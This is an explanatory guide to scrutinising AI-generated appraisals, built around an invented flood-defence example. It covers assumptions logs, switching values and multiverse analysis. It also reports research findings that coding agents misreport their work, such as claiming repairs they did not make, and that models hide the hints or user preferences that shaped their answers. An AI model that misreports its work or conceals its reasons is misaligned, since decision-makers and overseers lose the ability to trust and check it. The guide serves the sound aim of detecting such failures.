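# Explaining the assumptions and trade-offs of AI-generated analysis, and who answers for the decision

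## What has to be explained, and to whom

A machine-generated analysis is a forecast, estimate, appraisal or recommendation in which an AI system made all or most of the analytical choices. Those choices include which data to use, which cases to leave out, how many years to look ahead and what to count as a benefit. Economists, engineers, actuaries and policy advisers take these analyses to ministers, boards and councils, who then decide whether to commit money or change a rule. The decision-makers rarely have the time or training to redo the work. They depend on the professional to explain the assumptions behind it, but the professional may not have made any of the choices.

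An assumption is anything, stated or not, that the analysis takes as given but that could reasonably have been otherwise. For example, an appraisal that counts sixty years of benefits from a flood defence assumes that the defence will last that long. A trade-off is a gain for one objective or group that comes with a loss for another. A higher wall, for instance, may protect a town but send more water onto the farms downstream.

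Explaining assumptions and trade-offs was hard before AI. In the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025), an actuary who helped write the UK government's guidance on analysis says the explanation is often harder than the maths. But an analyst who chose a figure themselves can usually remember why, while a professional who got it from an AI system has to reconstruct the reason or admit that nobody has one.

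### Answering for an analysis

Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, including their decisions, to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition comes from the study of public administration. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed this narrow meaning. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist.

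Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences for the actor. Bovens includes it because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get results without the power to punish, and because a forum may also approve or reward.

Publication alone does not meet this standard, because it gives a forum material to examine but does not guarantee that any forum will examine it. A professional who attaches two hundred pages of model output to a recommendation has been transparent but has not yet had to answer any questions. Accountability also requires an actor who can bear the consequences. An AI system will produce reasons whenever a user asks for them, but a council cannot discipline it. The council can ask the professional to justify their own conduct,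 including the decision to rely on the output.

Sometimes nobody takes that decision. Default acceptance means adopting machine output unless someone objects, without judging it independently. It is close to automation bias, which the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes in *What goes into an explanation?* as over-relying on the outputs of AI systems. But automation bias is a failing of individuals, whereas default acceptance is a way of working that even careful people can adopt if their office's procedure treats silence as consent. A decision-maker who follows a machine-generated recommendation has not accepted it by default if they weighed it first and could have reached a different view.

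### Explaining the model and explaining the analysis

People who ask for an "explanation" of AI output may want either of two different things, and a good explanation of one can be useless to someone who wants the other.

People may want to know why a model gave the output it did. The field of explainable AI works on this problem. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) calls the answer a rationale explanation, a plain-language account of which inputs mattered most and how the model turned them into a result. Someone refused a bank loan can use it to contest the refusal or to improve their chances next time. The ICO lists five other types of explanation, which cover responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It divides each type into a part about process (how the organisation designed and governed the system) and a part about outcome (what happened in this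 case). According to the ICO, the primary aim of these explanations is to justify a particular result to the person whose interests are at stake.

A council choosing a flood defence needs to know what the analysis assumes and what would change its conclusion. A complete explanation of how the model works can still leave these questions open. If the appraisal is a spreadsheet with a single visible formula, anyone can trace the result back to the inputs. But understanding the formula doesn't settle whether the yearly figure for avoided damage is fair, whether floods in 2070 will resemble floods now, or whether another fair figure would reverse the advice.

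A professional can state and test the assumptions of an analysis without knowing what went on inside the AI system that produced it. But if no one can find the source of a number the system supplied, the professional has to say so, and then find independent support for the number or replace it.

### The four roles

The ICO advises organisations to fit an explanation to its audience, since staff, auditors and the people affected need different levels of detail. Inside government, the audiences for analysis have defined roles. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance on the quality of analysis, lists four: commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver. A team or committee may fill a role, but one person has overall accountability for each.

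The commissioner, usually the decision-maker or someone acting for them, requests the analysis, sets out what it has to do and accepts it as fit for purpose. The commissioner has to understand the problem well enough to say what is in scope, and should know the risks of a tight deadline or budget. Once the analysis is finished, the commissioner should understand its limits and use it only within them.

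The analyst designs the approach, agrees it with the commissioner, carries it out, checks it and acts on the assurer's findings. This role requires more understanding than any other, because the analyst has to know the data, the method and the reasons for each choice. The analyst must also record these in documents such as an assumptions log (a register of what the analysis takes as given and who agreed to it) and be ready to answer challenges.

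The assurer reviews the analyst's checks and adds more where they seem necessary. This covers both verification, which is checking that the work meets its specification, and validation, which is considering whether the analysis suits how people will use it. The assurer has to understand the method well enough to find fault with it, and may need to reconsider whether they are still qualified if the method changes midway.

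The approver checks the work of both and signs it off. The approver does not have to repeat the analysis, but must understand the evidence about its quality well enough to challenge it. With "black box" models, whose workings nobody can easily see or explain, the approver also confirms that someone has dealt with the risks and ethical questions.

The Government Analysis Function uses "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" for those that people must either meet or explain not meeting. The analyst "shall" describe any limitations, while the commissioner "should" understand and apply them, so the analyst has the firmer duty. One person may combine roles, except that the analyst and the assurer "shall" be different people, however small or urgent the job.

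In a machine-generated analysis, the AI system does most of the analyst's work. The AQuA Book's passages on AI describe a smaller role for AI, with a human analyst who defines the prediction, assesses the data, chooses how to test the model and builds the result into a wider analysis. They particularly emphasize the design of the analysis and subject experts' checks of the output. An AI system that picks the method, sets the assumptions and drafts the recommendation also does much of the design.

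The AI system has not taken over the analyst's role, because an individual must answer for that role. That individual is normally the professional who presents the work, who is then answerable as analyst for choices the machine made. Many professionals would say that the AI did the analysis and they reviewed it, but under the AQuA Book's rule that would leave the work without an analyst. If the professional is the analyst, somebody else has to be the assurer. Having the same AI system check its own appraisal does not meet this requirement, since that is at best the analyst's own checking. The commissioner and approver keep formal authority (the right to decide), even if real authority (effective control over what they decide) has moved towards the system that framed the options.

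### A flood wall or a catchment scheme

The following example and its numbers are invented. A council wants to protect a town from river flooding. An AI system compares a flood wall with a catchment scheme, which holds water back upstream with measures such as ponds and new woodland. The system recommends the wall.

| | Flood wall | Catchment scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the start | £40m | £15m |
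| Damage avoided each year | £2.0m | £1.2m |
| Upkeep each year | none entered | £0.3m |
| Net benefit each year | £2.0m | £0.9m |
| Present value of 60 years of net benefits, at 3.5% | £49.9m | £22.5m |
| Net present value | £9.9m | £7.5m |

The recommendation is based on the last row. Each option costs money now and brings benefits over sixty years, and a pound in year 60 is worth less than a pound today. People generally prefer to have a benefit sooner, and they expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. So before adding anything up, analysts convert each future amount into what it is worth today, its present value, which is called discounting.

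At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, £100 due in one year counts as £100 ÷ 1.035, or £96.62. For £100 due in two years the analyst divides by 1.035 twice and gets £93.35. In general, the analyst multiplies an amount due in year *t* by a discount factor:

discount factor = 1 ÷ (1.035)^*t*

The factor is 0.71 in year 10, 0.36 in year 30 and 0.13 in year 60. The £2.0m of damage that the wall avoids each year therefore counts as £1.93m in the first year, £1.42m in the tenth, £0.71m in the thirtieth and only £0.25m in the last. Because the yearly amount never changes, one multiplication replaces sixty. With payments at the end of each year, £1 a year for 60 years has a present value of

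(1 − 1.035^−60) ÷ 0.035 = £24.945.

Net present value is the present value of everything an option brings, minus the present value of everything it costs. Money spent at the start needs no discounting.

Wall: 2.0 × 24.945 − 40 = £9.9m

Scheme: (1.2 − 0.3) × 24.945 − 15 = £7.5m

Both figures are positive, so on these numbers either option is better than doing nothing. The wall comes out £2.4m ahead. Discounting at this rate reduces the wall's total benefits from £120m to £49.9m.

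The 3.5% comes from the Green Book, the UK government's guide to appraising proposals. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to it, builds the rate from four parts:

discount rate = pure time preference + catastrophic risk + (elasticity × growth)

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)

Pure time preference is plain impatience. Catastrophic risk is an allowance for disasters and other shocks that appraisals normally leave out. The term in brackets is the effect of growing wealth, calculated as the expected yearly growth in consumption per person multiplied by an elasticity, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. All four values are assumptions. HM Treasury itself cites plausible values for pure time preference from 0% to 1%, and estimates of the elasticity from 1.0 to 1.5. An elasticity of 1.5 would put the rate at 4.5%.

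The rate applies only to real amounts, from which the analyst has already removed general inflation, so adding an inflation rate to the discount rate gives a wrong answer. For simplicity, the example uses 3.5% for all sixty years. The Treasury's February 2026 schedule drops to 3.0% from year 31, which would raise the two net present values to about £10.8m and £7.8m, and the wall would still have the higher value.

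The University of York (2026) reported in November that the government had since cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3%. Mark Freeman, a professor at the university, co-led the review behind the change. The example uses the old rate, and an AI system working from older guidance could easily do the same without any notice that the rate is out of date.

The higher net present value also doesn't settle the choice under the government's own guidance. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the current edition treats value for money as a balanced judgement that no single metric determines, and says decision-makers should consider risk and unpriced effects as well as the monetised totals.

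### What the decision-maker should be able to ask

A forum, in Bovens's account, can question the adequacy of the information and also the legitimacy of the conduct. The council needs questions of both sorts, and the professional should be able to answer them without going back to the AI system:

- Where does the £2.0m a year come from? A flood model, past insurance claims and the AI system's own guess would each deserve a different degree of trust.
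- Does "damage" include injuries and deaths? HM Treasury discounts effects on health and life at a lower rate, 1.5% in its February guidance, so it matters whether someone left them out or folded them into the same total.
- Why does the wall have no upkeep?
- What makes sixty years the right period for both options, and why should the damage avoided stay the same throughout?
- How far would the wall's cost have to rise, or its benefits fall, before the catchment scheme came out ahead? A lead of £2.4m is small beside a £40m construction project.
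- Why 3.5%, and does the advice hold at the new rate?
- Which options did the AI system leave out? It might have considered a lower wall, or a smaller wall together with some of the upstream work.
- The wall costs £25m more at the start. What else could the council do with that money?
- Who gains and who loses under each option, and who will be paying for it in forty years' time?
- Which of these figures did you check yourself, who checked them independently of you, and what finding would have led you to advise against the wall?

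## Finding the assumptions in a machine-generated analysis

An AI system rarely lists all its assumptions. Some are in the user's request, and some are in the code the system ran. Others come from missing data, such as the flood wall's upkeep, which nobody entered.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examines code that language models write from short requests. It defines an implicit assumption as something that the request doesn't state but the code treats as true, where a different choice would also have satisfied the request but made the code behave differently. Even a seven-line function for finding two numbers that add up to a target contained four implicit assumptions. In the flood appraisal, the sixty-year period is an implicit assumption if nobody asked for it, because forty years or a hundred would also have answered the request.

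### Six places to look

Assumptions can enter an analysis in at least six places:

- The framing of the question. An appraisal that looks for the highest net present value assumes that this is what the council wants most.
- The data, including whatever the analyst excluded. An estimate of flood damage might leave out one extreme flood as a freak event.
- The measurement of terms. "Damage" could mean insured losses or the full cost of repairs, and it could also include lost trade and illness.
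- The choice of method. Ranking the options by homes protected per pound might produce a different winner.
- The method's own requirements. Using past floods to predict future damage only works if the river goes on behaving as it did.
- Omissions. A comparison of two flood defences that ignores the farms downstream treats the effect on them as zero.

These overlap, and a single figure can contain several assumptions. The figure of £2.0m for the damage the wall avoids each year depends on which floods the system counted, how it defined damage and how it averaged the results. Some assumptions are also value judgements, which evidence alone cannot settle.

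The list should also include choices that look purely technical. In 81% of Wu's 180 programming tasks, the model had to decide without instructions what the program should do when something went wrong. In an appraisal, counting blank cells as zero can amount to assuming that a flood wall needs no maintenance.

### Three ways to look sound and be wrong

Some assumptions are especially hard to find because the finished analysis looks the same whether or not they hold. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) describes three failures of this kind in studies of cause and effect. The title adapts "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's name for writing software by prompting an AI system and forgetting about the code. Bad software usually breaks and somebody notices, but a causal analysis can run without error and still produce a meaningless estimate. Ashton claims only that AI changes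 how often these failures occur, how visible they are and how persuasive the results look, not that it created them.

Method-data mismatch means applying a method to data that do not meet its requirements. In one of Ashton's cases, a health insurer wants to know whether a care programme reduced costs, and its analysts ask an AI system for a "difference-in-differences" estimate. This method compares the change in costs among people in the programme with the change among people outside it. It requires that costs in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the programme. The AI system reports a statistically significant saving, even though the analysts have only two periods of data from before the programme, too few to test this requirement, and the comparison group comes from a different insurance product with different rules.

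Ashton uses the term "confidence laundering" for presenting weak evidence as rigorous by relying on people's trust in polished output. An analyst could show a board the average costs of two groups before and after a programme, and the board would see that these were only descriptive figures. An AI system can turn the same data into a coefficient, confidence intervals, a chart and a paragraph about significant savings, which is more convincing but no more valid. The analyst need not intend to mislead anyone, and typically believes the method is being applied correctly.

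Invisible forking happens when someone tries several versions of an analysis and reports one, leaving no record of the others. A fork is a point in an analysis with two or more defensible options, and a specification is one complete set of choices at these forks. Ashton imagines an insurer that wants to know whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary scans. The first specification shows a 3% reduction, which isn't statistically significant. The analyst adjusts for age and sex (5%, p = 0.08), leaves out emergency scans (7%, p = 0.03) and then keeps only people who were continuously insured (9%, p = 0.01). Each step seems reasonable, and the team reports only the last result.

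A p-value of 0.01 means that, if the rule had no effect, a result at least this large would turn up one time in a hundred. That holds for an analyst who planned this one test. With four independent tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The insurer's four tests share much of their data, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still be above 5%. AI adds to the problem because trying a new specification takes seconds and the system keeps no audit trail unless someone arranges for one.

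### The reading test

Another of Ashton's cases shows how little the output may reveal. Thirty school districts adopt a reading programme in 2023, and the state education agency wants to know whether it worked. An analyst asks an AI system for an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the results before a change, extends it forward and attributes any departure from it to the change. The system reports a statistically significant improvement in the share of pupils who read proficiently (p < 0.01). It includes confidence intervals and a standard correction for the similarity between consecutive years' results.

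But the state also changed its reading test in 2023. The new test has a different scale and different cut-off scores for "proficient".

Suppose that 50% of pupils were proficient every year up to 2022, and that 56% of the same pupils would pass under the new cut-off. Extending the old trend gives 50% for 2023. The actual result is 56%, so the programme's estimated effect is six percentage points, although no child reads any better. The arithmetic is correct, and including more pupils would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the six-point error.

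The school board cannot learn this from the report. Someone has to know that an interrupted time series needs the same measure before and after the change, and then look up the test's history. Results from districts that never adopted the programme would also help, since a new test would probably have shifted their 2023 scores too.

Ashton's cases are composites, which she developed from her own experience and with AI assistance. They show how these failures can happen, but not how often. In a companion study, she plans to give AI systems data sets with known right answers or deliberate flaws, and test whether the systems describe valid and invalid analyses differently.

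### The Analysis Contract

Ashton's proposed remedy is the Analysis Contract, which an analyst completes before an AI system runs anything. It has three conditions.

The analyst first lists what the method requires of the data. If the data fail certain requirements, the analyst either stops or presents the work as description, without claims about causes. For other requirements, the analyst tests how much the result depends on them and documents the test, or moves on to further requirements specific to that design.

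The analyst next audits the actual data set, recording who produced it and how they processed it, and checking whether anyone changed how the outcome was coded. Ashton considers a simple graph of the raw data the most important check. For a difference-in-differences study, this graph shows the outcome over time for each group.

Finally, the analyst chooses one main specification, states what would make them distrust its result, and promises to disclose every specification they try. They also say whether their team has a stake in the answer.

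In the reading case, the audit should have revealed the new test. However, nobody has systematically field-tested the contract, and Ashton expects organisations that reward good news to treat such commitments as flexible. She therefore wants a check that the analyst cannot carry out alone. A professional who receives a finished appraisal is also too late to commit to anything before seeing the result, but can still work out what the method requires and audit the data.

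### Searching the record

The search for assumptions should begin with the code and logs, because an AI system's report of its own work may be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that carry out long programming tasks. They compared 435 of the systems' work reports with records of what the systems had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). According to one report, the system had repaired a database by adding a routine to create the missing tables. The routine existed, but it discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The user found out when the same errors came back.

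The 37% comes from software development, and the rate for economic appraisals could be higher or lower. But users of an appraisal get less warning of a false claim. If a system reports that it tested several discount rates when it tested only one, no error message will appear.

A second AI system can help compare the report with the logs, particularly if it has specific instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a procedure based on the kinds of misreporting they had found, such as overstated success and evidence that came from somewhere else. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, compared with about 80% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

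Even an honest written account may not specify exactly what an analyst did. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) examined 420 claims from 20 papers that AI agents had failed to reproduce, and attributed 47 of these failures (11%) to papers and documentation that did not specify a single analysis. Code is less ambiguous. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers used the code and its output to recover the choices behind 40 AI-run studies, and compared the resulting statistical models on 174 decisions. A professional reading the code for an appraisal should look for filters that drop cases, default settings, rules for missing values and numbers typed straight into formulas. The logs may also show specifications that the system tried and abandoned.

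The professional then traces each input to its source by finding the original document and confirming that it contains the number and that the number refers to the same thing, place and period. A citation from the system is only a starting point. Ashton gives the example of a claim repeated in industry reports, supposedly from MIT, that language models are 34% more likely to use words such as "definitely" when they are wrong. She followed the claim from one website to another, which gave no source.

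Anyone checking the analysis needs to compare the prompt with the question the decision-maker asked. The audit criteria in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), an experiment with several AI analysts, start with a similar check. They award 10 points for an analysis that precisely defines and estimates the quantity in the original specification, and none for one that estimates the wrong quantity. They also cover whether the analyst built the variables as specified, reported any deviations and "actually" ran the analysis. In the flood example, the council wanted to protect a town. If the professional asked the AI system for the option with the highest net present value, they had already decided what "best" meant. Follow-up messages need checking too, because a request to "strengthen the case for the wall" is no longer a request to compare options.

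The last step is to ask what must be true for the method to give a useful answer. Ranking two flood defences by net present value is useful only if every effect that matters has a money value, the period of comparison is sensible, and the council can raise £40m as easily as £15m. None of these conditions appears as a number in the spreadsheet, so tracing the inputs will not reveal them.

### Asking the system

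After this search, it is worth asking the AI system what it assumed. Wu's prompt has a model list every design decision in the code that the original request did not require, and name a realistic alternative to each. The alternatives turn a vague caveat into something a person can test. Leading questions are less useful. Ashton warns that an analyst who asks whether the data meet a method's requirements may get a confident yes, because the wording suggests that the analyst wants one.

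A professional who relies on the resulting list alone will miss some assumptions. Wu compared the models' lists with reference lists of 676 assumptions, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a list misses real assumptions or includes wrong ones. The best combination of open-source models scored 0.82 on a lenient standard. When each description also had to identify the same decision as the reference list, the best score was 0.66. Methods without a language model scored close to zero on that stricter test, so the models' lists are still useful.

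Wu's prompt is a question about what the code does, and anyone can check the answer by reading the code. An answer about why the system chose sixty years or £2.0m is much harder to check. Its usefulness is limited by its faithfulness, the degree to which an AI system's stated reasons are the ones that produced its output.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers cannot look up a model's true reasons, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they infer that the hint influenced it. They then check whether the hint appears in the model's chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer.

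Young (2026) summarises the earlier results in *Lie to Me*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, that shifted the models' answers but went unmentioned in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long chains of thought. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted an influential hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long and detailed explanation may still leave out what influenced the answer.

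Young repeated the experiment on 12 models, most of them newer, whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of them, the model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% to 90% across models.

Acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint. It was lowest (36%) when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given before, and next lowest (54%) when the hint was an expert's opinion. Both have close equivalents in an office, where an AI system may have access to an earlier draft or a senior colleague's opinion.

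These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them, so none of them is a faithfulness rate for AI systems in general. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Classifying the same responses by a second method raised Young's overall figure from 70% to 83%.

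Readers of the final answer see even less. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A professional who receives only the finished appraisal may therefore miss an influence that appears in the model's reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to office work. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of what the user would prefer. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in material the model received through a tool, such as a file it opened. It was either a plain summary of the user's views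 or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

Between 43% and 58% of the answers followed the preference, depending on the condition. In all 15 models, the chain of thought was less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the evidence came through a tool or was only implicit. An AI system working on the flood appraisal might read a folder of project emails, including one showing that the council leader wants the wall. These results suggest that the email could affect the recommendation without being mentioned in the reasoning.

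Instructions to be open did not reliably solve this. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between the user's message and the tool shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of those seven, it shrank mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling models that a system would monitor their reasoning made only small differences.

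Some of a model's processing may never appear in its text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that several leading models became more accurate after researchers added meaningless filler text.

Young used exam questions and Gema and colleagues used matters of opinion, so neither set of rates applies directly to an economic appraisal. Both studies show that a plausible account of the reasons for an answer can leave out something that changed it.

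### What a stated rationale is good for

If the AI system's stated reason for using sixty years is that engineers expect the wall to last that long, the professional can ask the engineers. Their answer will support or undermine the figure, regardless of what actually led the system to use it. A stated rationale is useful as a set of claims to check, and once someone has checked a claim, the figure rests on the evidence they found.

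A rationale can also reveal a problem. If the reasoning mentions the council leader's preference, the professional should take that seriously, but the preference may have had an effect even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can be informative for monitoring even when they are not fully faithful. In Gema and colleagues' study, the chain of thought added little information. They asked another AI system to pick out answers that had followed a planted preference, and it ranked such an answer above other answers 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reading the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points. A weaker monitor gained slightly more.

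If the professional suspects that the email influenced the appraisal, they can use the researchers' method and rerun the appraisal without the email. They should run it several times with the email and several times without, because an AI system can give different answers to the same request. A consistent difference would be better evidence than the system's own explanation of its answer.

### An assumptions log for the flood appraisal

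The assumptions found in the search belong in an assumptions log. According to the Government Analysis Function, the log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. Decisions go in a separate log. The guidance also says that the documentation for an analysis should state whether its data and assumptions have a limited lifespan. That would have helped with a discount rate that the government later changed.

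For machine-generated work, the log also has to record whether a person or the AI system made each choice. Given the evidence on faithfulness, the system's stated reason is not an adequate entry under "why" on its own. The professional can record that reason, but should keep it separate from any evidence that supports the figure.

The log below continues the invented example. The professional has read the prompt, the spreadsheet and the logs, and has found that the council's engineers supplied the figures for the building costs and the upkeep of the catchment scheme. The professional still has to calculate how each assumption affects the recommendation.

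| Assumption | Source | Who chose it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best option has the highest net present value | The prompt; the council asked only how to protect the town | Person (the professional) | Ask the council what it wants to achieve |
| A wall and a catchment scheme are the only options worth comparing | None found | AI system | Ask engineers about a lower wall or a combination |
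| The wall costs £40m and the scheme £15m | Engineers' early estimates | People (the engineers) | Compare with the final costs of similar projects |
| The wall avoids £2.0m of damage a year and the scheme £1.2m | None found | AI system | Commission a flood model; compare with past insurance claims |
| Damage does not include injuries or deaths | No entry in the spreadsheet | AI system | Ask what the damage figures cover; look for local casualty records |
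| The damage avoided stays the same every year | One figure repeated sixty times | AI system | Compare with projections of rainfall and new building |
| Both options last sixty years | None found | AI system | Ask engineers for the expected life of each |
| The scheme costs £0.3m a year to maintain | Engineers' estimate | People (the engineers) | Compare with the budgets of existing schemes |
| The wall costs nothing to maintain | A blank cell, which the spreadsheet counts as zero | AI system | Look up maintenance costs for existing walls |
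| The discount rate is 3.5% in every year | An out-of-date government rate | AI system | Look up the current Treasury guidance |
| Effects on farms downstream do not matter | No entry in the spreadsheet | AI system | Model the river downstream; consult the farmers |

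## Testing which assumptions decide the result

The log for the flood appraisal contains eleven assumptions. Checking them all thoroughly could take months, so the professional first needs to know which ones could reverse the recommendation.

### Changing one assumption at a time

A one-way sensitivity test changes one assumption, keeps the others fixed and recalculates the result. If the wall avoids £1.95m of damage a year instead of £2.0m, its net present value falls from £9.9m to £8.6m, which is still more than the catchment scheme's £7.5m. If it avoids £1.8m a year, its net present value falls to £4.9m, which is less than the scheme's.

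The answer depends on which test value the analyst picks. Someone who tries £1.95m and stops there can report that the recommendation survived a sensitivity test. A switching value removes this freedom, because it is the value of an assumption at which the recommended option changes. To find it for the wall's yearly benefit, the analyst sets the wall's net present value equal to the scheme's:

benefit × 24.945 − 40 = 7.45

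benefit = 47.45 ÷ 24.945 = £1.90m

If the wall avoids less than £1.90m of damage a year, the scheme has the higher value. The same method works for the other figures in the appraisal.

| Assumption | Value used | Switching value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the wall avoids each year | £2.0m | £1.90m | 5% lower |
| Cost of building the wall | £40m | £42.4m | 6% higher |
| Upkeep of the wall each year | none | £0.10m | any upkeep above about £98,000 |
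| Damage the scheme avoids each year | £1.2m | £1.30m | 8% higher |
| Cost of setting up the scheme | £15m | £12.6m | 16% lower |
| Upkeep of the scheme each year | £0.3m | £0.20m | a third lower |

The discount rate and the sixty-year period have switching values too.

The professional has to compare each switching value with the range in which the true value could plausibly lie, because a small percentage in the last column doesn't necessarily mean a weak assumption. A figure that engineers have measured to within 1%, for example, is safe even if a 5% error would reverse the advice. The wall's upkeep looks weak by this test. The AI system left it blank, and £98,000 is only about a quarter of one per cent of the cost of building the wall.

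Switching values also make it easier to consult experts. An engineer may not be able to say what the wall will cost to maintain over sixty years, but can probably say whether maintenance will cost more than £98,000 a year.

One-way tests can miss a problem when several assumptions are slightly wrong together. If the wall costs 4% more than expected (£41.6m), its net present value is £8.3m and it still beats the scheme. If the cost is right but the wall avoids 3% less damage (£1.94m a year), its net present value is £8.4m and it also beats the scheme. But if both happen, its net present value falls to £6.8m and the scheme is better.

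A switching value is enough when one number is in serious doubt and the others are well established. It is also useful for showing that an assumption doesn't decide the result, when the assumption's plausible values lie far from the point where the advice changes. It cannot help with choices that have no number to vary, such as what to count as damage.

### A grid of two forks

Multiverse analysis means running many defensible specifications and reporting how the conclusion varies across them. Two analytic choices with two options each are enough to illustrate this.

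The flood appraisal has to assume either that the wall holds in extreme floods or that it fails. A flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cause £20m of damage adds £0.2m to the average yearly damage. If the wall could not stop that flood, it would prevent an average of £1.8m of damage a year instead of £2.0m.

The other choice is whether to count business interruption, the income that firms lose while a flood keeps them closed. Counting it adds £0.2m a year to the wall's benefits and £0.1m to the scheme's. Both options are defensible, since a town council may care about every lost sale, while a national government may reason that customers will spend the money elsewhere.

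| Does the wall hold in extreme floods? | Business interruption | Wall | Scheme | Higher value (lead before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out | £9.9m | £7.5m | Wall, by £2.4m |
| Yes | Counted | £14.9m | £9.9m | Wall, by £4.9m |
| No | Left out | £4.9m | £7.5m | Scheme, by £2.5m |
| No | Counted | £9.9m | £9.9m | Scheme, by £0.06m |

The ranking in all four cells depends only on whether the wall holds. Counting business interruption changes the size of the lead but not which option ranks first. The council should therefore ask structural engineers about extreme floods before it pays for a survey of local firms.

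The last row is almost a tie, however, and another £2,200 a year in benefits from the wall would reverse its result. If the engineers expect the wall to fail, the business figures will matter after all.

The grid also shows that a switching value depends on the rest of the specification. If the analysis leaves out business interruption, the scheme overtakes the wall when the other damage the wall avoids falls below £1.90m a year. Counting business interruption lowers that threshold to £1.80m.

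The wall is the better option in two of the four cells. This would mean a 50% chance overall only if all four cells were equally likely, and nobody has estimated how likely the wall is to fail.

A grid is worth building when several assumptions lie near their switching values, or when the doubt is about a definition or a method. If each of the eleven assumptions in the log had two defensible options, the grid would have 2¹¹, or 2,048, specifications. A computer can calculate them in seconds, but somebody still has to judge whether each option is defensible.

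### When many people analyse the same data

Researchers have measured how much these choices matter by giving many teams the same data. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were and nine did not, as *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recounts. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested a hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The features the researchers could identify in the analyses explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng note in *ForkSCOPE* (2026).

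These questions might have been unusually contentious. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, reports reanalyses of one claim from each of 100 studies, chosen by stratified random sampling. At least five analysts worked independently on each claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. According to *Same Data, Different Results*, a summary of the project by the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, most reanalyses still supported the original study's main claim, although the size of the effect often differed. Experienced researchers disagreed too, and observational studies were less robust than experiments.

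Many-analyst studies take too much work for ordinary decisions. One on financial markets involved 343 researchers and about 27 person-years of work, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). AI systems have made such studies easy to run, but they have also made it just as easy to search for a convenient answer through invisible forking.

### Steering an AI analyst

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu had AI systems test three hypotheses. The first concerned referees and red cards, the second whether AI tools slow programmers down, and the third whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology. The researchers fixed the quantity to estimate and left most other choices to the AI analysts. They used four language models and five personas (instructions that give the analyst a particular attitude).

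An AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). Even the runs that passed disagreed widely, and their estimates on television news ranged from negative to positive.

The persona also affected the conclusions. Support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one on the television question, and 66 points higher on the programming question. But the confirmation-seeking persona came with extreme instructions to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to mention this in the report. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

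The auditor rejected 53% to 57% of the runs by the two confirmation-seeking personas and 21% to 23% of the runs by the other personas. These rejections narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it.

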